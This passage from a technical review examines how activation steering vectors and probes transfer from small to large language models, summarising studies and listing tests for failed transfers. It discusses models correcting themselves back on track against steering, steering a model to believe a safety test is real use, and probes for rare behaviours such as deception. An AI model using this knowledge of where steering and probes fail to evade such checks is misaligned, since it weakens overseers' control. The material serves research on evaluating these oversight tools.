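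It is less clear why the steered model could then stay on topic. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 points with no earlier text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, while the text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they used only corrections after which the answer had improved, so the comparison probably overstates the unexplained share.

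#### When the steering is helpful

The same tendency could weaken steering that a developer wants. If a vector meant to make answers more honest or cautious produces text that looks like a mistake, the model may correct it, because it has no way to tell helpful steering from harmful steering. Ordinary instructions can increase the risk. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts to 31.7% and recoveries to 14.8%. The instruction had less effect on smaller models, so tests on a small model could miss the problem.

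But these vectors pulled the model away from the question, which a vector for refusal or shorter reasoning might not do. The experiments didn't test steering for safety. Even with irrelevant vectors and no extra instruction, the 70B model recovered in fewer than 4% of its responses. For now, this kind of resistance is a reason to check the large model's steered answers for restarts, but not to expect steering to fail.

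### Differences that size does not explain

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on a much wider range of models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters:

- **DoLa** compares the next-word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. It is meant to make answers more factual.
- **Function vectors** add up the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads examples of a task. The sum then goes into the residual stream in place of the examples.
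- **Task vectors** take a whole activation from a prompt with examples and use it to replace the activation in a prompt without them.

They tested DoLa on 10 models and the two kinds of vector on up to 36. The vector tests covered 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which a vector reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

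| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings raised the share of function vectors that reached 90% from 20% to 52%. Many apparent failures therefore came from a poor choice of strength or number of heads. Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half the accuracy achieved with examples.

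Larger models weren't consistently worse. In the task-vector test, all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did reasonably well, while results for smaller models varied more. DoLa clearly helped only the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It lowered Qwen2 72B's accuracy on one measure of truthfulness from 44% to 39%, but it also failed to help several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

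Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, number of attention heads, vocabulary and other design features, but found no general pattern that explained the failures. On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models, while task vectors worked worse. Raj also found that the usable range of strengths depended on the model, even though all four models in that experiment had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

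Training can change how a model responds to an intervention even when size and architecture stay the same. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on another model's written reasoning. The test questions had tempting wrong answers, such as those people reach by ignoring how common something is. The steering direction came from a probe on activations recorded before the answer began.

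In the ordinary Llama model, the rate of tempting wrong answers rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, and none of the answers were incoherent. Intervening in the distilled model at four layers, including the one where its probe worked best, produced only small, irregular changes. At layer 31, for example, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points across the range of strengths. A probe could still separate the two kinds of question from the distilled model's activations.

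One possible reason is that the distilled model reasons at length before answering, which gives it more opportunity to correct a bias. The vector also had a fixed scale and may have been too weak for this model. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that a calibrated vector, or steering at several layers, would work. Not all reasoning models resist steering, as Vitenko showed with Qwen3. Still, a developer who wants to steer a large reasoning model should choose a small model that also had reasoning training.

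### What stays similar across models

Tan and colleagues give a more encouraging result for small models as proxies. They defined *steerability* as how much the model's average preference for the intended answer rises per unit of strength:

s = slope of mean(m) against α

Here m is the difference between the logits of the two answers, and α ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The paper concludes that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model, because the same datasets tended to have high steerability in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

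The conclusion is about which behaviours respond best, not how strongly a model responds overall. If every behaviour were half as steerable in the larger model, the rank correlation would still be 1, so the finding is compatible with a decline like the one in Llama 2. The larger model, Qwen, also responded less consistently when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and altered prompts was 0.69 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama.

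Billa found that a small model can predict such a ranking without being steered. Across 24 pairs of simple categories, Billa measured how often the logit lens picked out the right word in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering in Qwen 7B and 0.85 in Llama 8B. It can therefore help a developer choose concepts to try on a larger model, at least when the aim is to change a single word and the larger model has no more than about 8 billion parameters.

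### Setting the failures against the successes

Both the failures and the successes include models with 70 billion parameters, but they tested different tasks and set the strength in different ways.

| Largest model | What steering was meant to change | How researchers set the strength | Result in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Choice between a refusing and a complying answer | Not scaled to activations | Weaker effect than in the 7B model |
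| Larger Gemma 3 models | Answer to a factual question | Tried many values on each model | Incoherent before the answer changed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Topic of an explanation | Tuned for each feature | Usually worked, with 3.8% recoveries |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Probability of words for a concept | Scaled to activations and tuned | Worked |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harmful tool calls | Scaled to the spread of activations and tuned | Worked |
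| Qwen3 235B | Rechecking in mathematical reasoning | Scaled to activations and tuned | Worked, with some loss of accuracy |

The last two rows are the transfers by Bonás and colleagues and Vitenko. Together with the Qwen2.5 result, they show that a model with 70 billion or more parameters can still respond strongly to a single vector. The decline in Llama 2 isn't a general rule even for refusal, since the experiments on harmful tool calls had large effects when they pushed a 70B model towards or away from refusing. Those experiments used a newer model and a different test, so they don't show what caused the decline.

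Tuning probably explains part of the contrast. Vitenko's 235B model needed twice the intervention strength that the 8B and 30B models did, so a comparison at one fixed strength could have made it look resistant.

Tuning doesn't explain the Gemma 3 result, where higher strengths only made the larger models incoherent. The difference may lie in the task. A model can easily refuse a request or comply, and recheck a calculation or move on, so the vector only has to make one option more likely. To call a caracara an owl, the model has to contradict a fact it has learned, and a larger model may have learned it more firmly. But the Gemma 3 experiment also used much cruder vectors, which could explain the result instead. Steering the same Gemma 3 models towards a general trait and towards a false fact, with vectors built from many examples for both, would show whether the task or the method matters.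 Until then, success on a small model is weak evidence that a larger one can be steered into a false belief, including the belief that a safety test is real use.

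## Transfers that look successful and are not, and the tests that expose them

A failed transfer rarely produces an error. A fitted matrix turns any source vector into one with the right number of dimensions for the target, even if the target has no matching direction. If the matrix shrinks the vector almost to zero, rescaling the result to length 1 removes the only sign of the loss. A probe likewise scores every activation even when it performs close to chance, as the mathematics probe did on GPT-OSS-20B. Developers therefore have to judge a transfer by other measures, and several of the usual ones can look good when the transfer has failed.

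### Averages over behaviours

Chen and colleagues built steering vectors for 20 European languages. Each vector was the difference between a model's average activation on text in the target language and on English text. They gave the steered models 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language, and used software to identify the language of each answer. Without steering, the models answered in the target language at most 1% of the time.

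The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language. In the nine languages it leaves out, the transferred vectors worked at most 1% of the time.

| Language | 2B, native vector | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 9 | 62 |
| Italian | 69 | 7 | 56 |
| Dutch | 67 | 9 | 53 |
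| Swedish | 69 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 32 | 22 |

In the ten languages where the native vectors worked at least 20% of the time, the average success rate was 58% with native vectors and 20% with transferred ones. Averaged over all the languages, the transferred vectors seem to do much better, keeping about 70% of the native vectors' effect. But more than half of the transferred vectors' total comes from French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, where the native vectors barely worked. Success in the source model did not predict successful transfer either, since Greek had the best result in the 2B model but transferred poorly.

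Chen and colleagues divided each transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's and capped the result at 1. Most ratios were close to 0 or 1, so a vector usually transferred almost fully or hardly at all. However, a high ratio doesn't show that the transferred vector works if the native vector also fails. Polish and Romanian count as perfect transfers to the 9B model, although only about 1% of the answers were in the right language.

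Languages more common in the map's training text tended to transfer better, perhaps because errors on rare languages add little to the total error that a least-squares fit minimizes. Chen and colleagues similarly explain why structural SAE features transferred more consistently than semantic ones: structural features tend to be active more often, so they account for more of the variation that the map learns to reproduce. As with the languages, some semantic features transferred well and others badly.

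Both models have a usable direction for Greek, because the native vectors worked in both. Transfer from the 9B model to the 2B model also worked 48% of the time. The map from 2B to 9B therefore probably caused the Greek result, and refitting it with Greek text would test this. If refitting didn't help, the 9B model's direction might lie in dimensions that no map from the 2B model can reach.

Even a feature that keeps its role after transfer can gain another. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that helps switch off an attention head. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still helped switch off one head, but it also helped activate another. Testing only for the original role would have missed the new one.

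### Averages over inputs

A steering vector can also have the right effect on average and the wrong effect on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. They built native vectors from seven kinds of prompt and recorded how steering changed m, the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer.

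All seven kinds of steering vector raised the average m but lowered m on 29–43% of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. An average can easily hide these decreases. For example, if steering raises m by 1 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.4.

Braun and colleagues looked for a way to predict which datasets would cause trouble. Each training pair i gives its own difference between the activations for the two answers:

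dᵢ = hᵢ(positive) − hᵢ(negative)

The steering vector v is the average of these differences. If they all point in roughly the same direction, their cosine similarities with v are high. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along v:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

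μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along v. The two groups hardly overlapped in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) recommends these measures as a practical diagnostic and argues that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

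Both measures can be computed before any steering, but the evidence for them comes from native vectors in one model. For a transfer, the developer should compute them from the target's activations along the transferred direction, because good values in the source don't show how the map changed the vector. Poor separation is a useful warning, but good separation is weaker evidence because a direction that detects a behaviour well can still be almost useless for steering, as the probe direction in Qwen3.5 9B was.

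### The error of the map

Researchers usually measure a map's error on ordinary text, where a rare behaviour barely affects it. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in 1,000 and shifts the target's activation by 20 units, while activations typically lie 100 units from their average. The shift then contributes about 0.001 × 20² = 0.4 to a total variance of 100² = 10,000, or 0.004%. A map that missed the shift would have nearly the same error as one that reproduced it. The language experiment shows this problem in practice, because a single map, with a single error figure, transferred the German vector almost perfectly but lost the Greek one.

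Errors can also be much larger on the text an intervention targets. Vitenko's translation tool recovered 63% of the variation in Qwen3-1.7B's activations on web and chat text, but only 30% on the model's mathematical reasoning. Although the tool isn't a map between models, a developer who tested it only on ordinary text would likewise have underestimated its error on the reasoning. The steering direction built with the tool still shortened the model's reasoning, so a large error doesn't prove that an intervention will fail.

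A more relevant check is to run examples with and without the behaviour through both models, map the source's average activation difference into the target's space, and compare it with the target's own difference. Both models must get the same prompts, because Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 and still steer about equally well. A low cosine similarity is therefore a reason to investigate, but only a steering test can show whether the transfer failed.

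### A visible effect

Steering can also produce the intended behaviour for reasons unrelated to the intended direction. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with function vectors, which are the summed outputs of selected attention heads on examples of a task. They gave each model a new question after ten examples with shuffled answers, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". The function vector was meant to restore the correct answer.

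They compared the direction with others of the same length on 64 new prompts per model. The score is the gain in the correct answer's log probability relative to a wrong answer's, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from copying in an unshuffled prompt's activations at all the remaining layers.

| Direction added | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
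| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Difference between unshuffled and shuffled prompts, same question | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| The same difference, averaged over other questions | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked, but in Qwen a vector for another task worked at least as well, so the improvement in Qwen is no evidence that the intended vector carried information about the past tense. A comparison with only a random direction wouldn't have revealed this, because the intended vector was three times as effective as the random one. Each model was tested on only one task and at one layer, so the difference may come from the tasks and not the models.

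The function vectors were also much larger than the natural change in activation. Unshuffling the examples typically changed the activation at the same layer by a vector of length 2.7 in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama, and the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. A developer who tunes a vector's strength for the largest effect may therefore end up with one that works quite differently from the model's normal processing.

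Tuning can make a random direction look useful. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) ran the same search over layers, strengths and token positions for random vectors as for the real ones. On school-level mathematics problems in 12 languages, the real vectors scored 65.9 and the random ones 62.4. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was at most 1.3 points. According to the paper, such a search can partly adapt any direction to the task, so an untuned random direction is too weak a baseline.

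### Unmeasured side effects

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also change many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, defined 67 behaviours, such as empathy, asking clarifying questions and detecting harmful intent. They built a native vector for each behaviour in three models and kept the vectors that reliably changed their intended behaviour. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

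| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs of behaviours with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ong and colleagues almost always used strengths at which the text passed checks for fluency and repetition, so those checks wouldn't have revealed these side effects. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

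The general pattern was similar in all three models. About 64% of the variation came from a trade-off between elaborate and brief answers. For example, steering that increased initiative usually also added examples and explanations. But the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models. Safety behaviours also differed, with strictness about refusing following the trade-off closely in Qwen and much less in the Gemma models.

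At least 552 of the 1,676 significant side effects in the 12B Gemma model, about a third, had no significant counterpart in the smaller Gemma model, which had 1,124. Part of the difference may come from steering strength, because the 12B model generally tolerated stronger steering before its text deteriorated. Tests on a small model can therefore indicate that a vector will make the target's answers longer or shorter, but they can't rule out a particular side effect in the target.

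The cosine similarity between two steering vectors doesn't reliably predict how steering towards one behavior will affect the other. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that the two effects have opposite signs. A steering vector's similarity to a refusal vector also didn't correlate positively with the measured change in refusal, so it is a poor safety check.

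Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast based on one to two thousand unsteered responses per model. They trained a probe for each behaviour and fitted a linear map from the steered layer to a later one in the same model. The forecast was right about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases where it predicted the largest effects, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. That can help a developer decide what to test first, but the forecast is wrong too often to replace the tests.

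The scores warrant some caution. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but one human rater's scores met the researchers' standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Tests to run on the target

Each of these failures has a corresponding test. The developer should fix the layer, strength and any alarm threshold first, then run the tests on examples that were not used to choose those settings.

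| Test | Failure it exposes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions with the same tuning | Any disturbance of this size would help | Random directions do nearly as well |
| Directions from shuffled labels or other behaviours | The effect isn't specific | These directions do nearly as well |
| Native direction from a small sample | The map lost the direction | The native direction works much better |
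| Results per behaviour and per input | A good average conceals failures | Some behaviours barely change, or many inputs move the wrong way |
| Difficult capability questions and side-effect scores | The target loses abilities or changes in other ways | Accuracy falls, or unrelated behaviours change |
| Recall at the working threshold, for probes | A good AUROC conceals missed cases | The probe catches few positives |

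**Control directions.** Shuffling the labels in the source model and then mapping the resulting direction tests the whole transfer, including anything the map adds. One shuffle isn't enough, because in Llama 3.1 70B a single direction from shuffled labels raised harmful tool calls as much as the native direction. With 19 shuffled directions, a direction that carried no information about the labels would beat them all only one time in 20. Each shuffled direction needs the same length as the real one and the same search for a good strength. The developer should also include directions for related behaviours, because the Qwen result shows that a vector can easily beat a random direction without being specific to the target behaviour.

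**The native comparison.** Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. A developer with a small sample should therefore build several native vectors from different subsets and look at the range of results. If the native vectors work and the transferred one doesn't, as with Greek, the map is the likely problem. If neither works, as with Hungarian, the problem may be the layer, the strength or the behaviour itself. If only the transferred vector works, as with French, the native vector is a poor benchmark and the ratio between them means little.

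The share of inputs on which steering moves the model's answer the wrong way is easiest to measure with two-choice questions, because the logits give an exact value for each question. Free-form answers vary between attempts, so the developer needs several answers per prompt, both with and without steering.

**Capabilities and side effects.** Capability tests should use questions hard enough that the unsteered target gets many wrong. Vitenko's steering lowered scores on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every model size, a larger drop than on easier questions. To test for side effects, the developer can start with the behaviours flagged in the forecast and add the safety behaviours that matter most for the product.

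**Probe thresholds.** A developer can set a probe's threshold using only harmless examples, which are usually plentiful, but these must come from the target model. If the threshold flags ten of 1,000 such examples, the measured false alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Measuring recall also requires positive examples from the target model.

### When the target rarely shows the behaviour

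Some of these tests can't be run if the target model hardly ever does what the developer wants to detect or prevent. If a probe catches three of five positive examples, its measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

Steering against a rare behaviour is just as hard to evaluate. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of the target model's responses, a developer would need about 47,000 responses with steering and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by half. If the behaviour never appears, the developer can't measure a reduction. They can still test whether steering in the opposite direction increases it, but the two directions often need different strengths and can differ in effectiveness.

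Substitutes for natural examples have weaknesses. Prompts that provoke the behaviour may produce activations that differ from those in unprompted cases. The target can read examples written by another model, but reading about a deception may not activate the same features as carrying one out. Fine-tuning the target to misbehave produces real examples, but they come from a changed model, and fine-tuning alone can make a probe less accurate.

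Testing a probe on steered activations can be circular. If a developer adds a steering vector v with strength α at the layer the probe reads, the probe's score changes by

α · (w · v)

where w is the probe's weight vector. When the probe and the steering vector come from the same source examples, w and v will often point in similar directions, so the score rises automatically. The probe can pass this test without being able to detect the behaviour when the target produces it unaided. The developer can still measure false alarms, lost capabilities and side effects, but recall on the target's own rare behaviour stays unknown until enough real cases appear.
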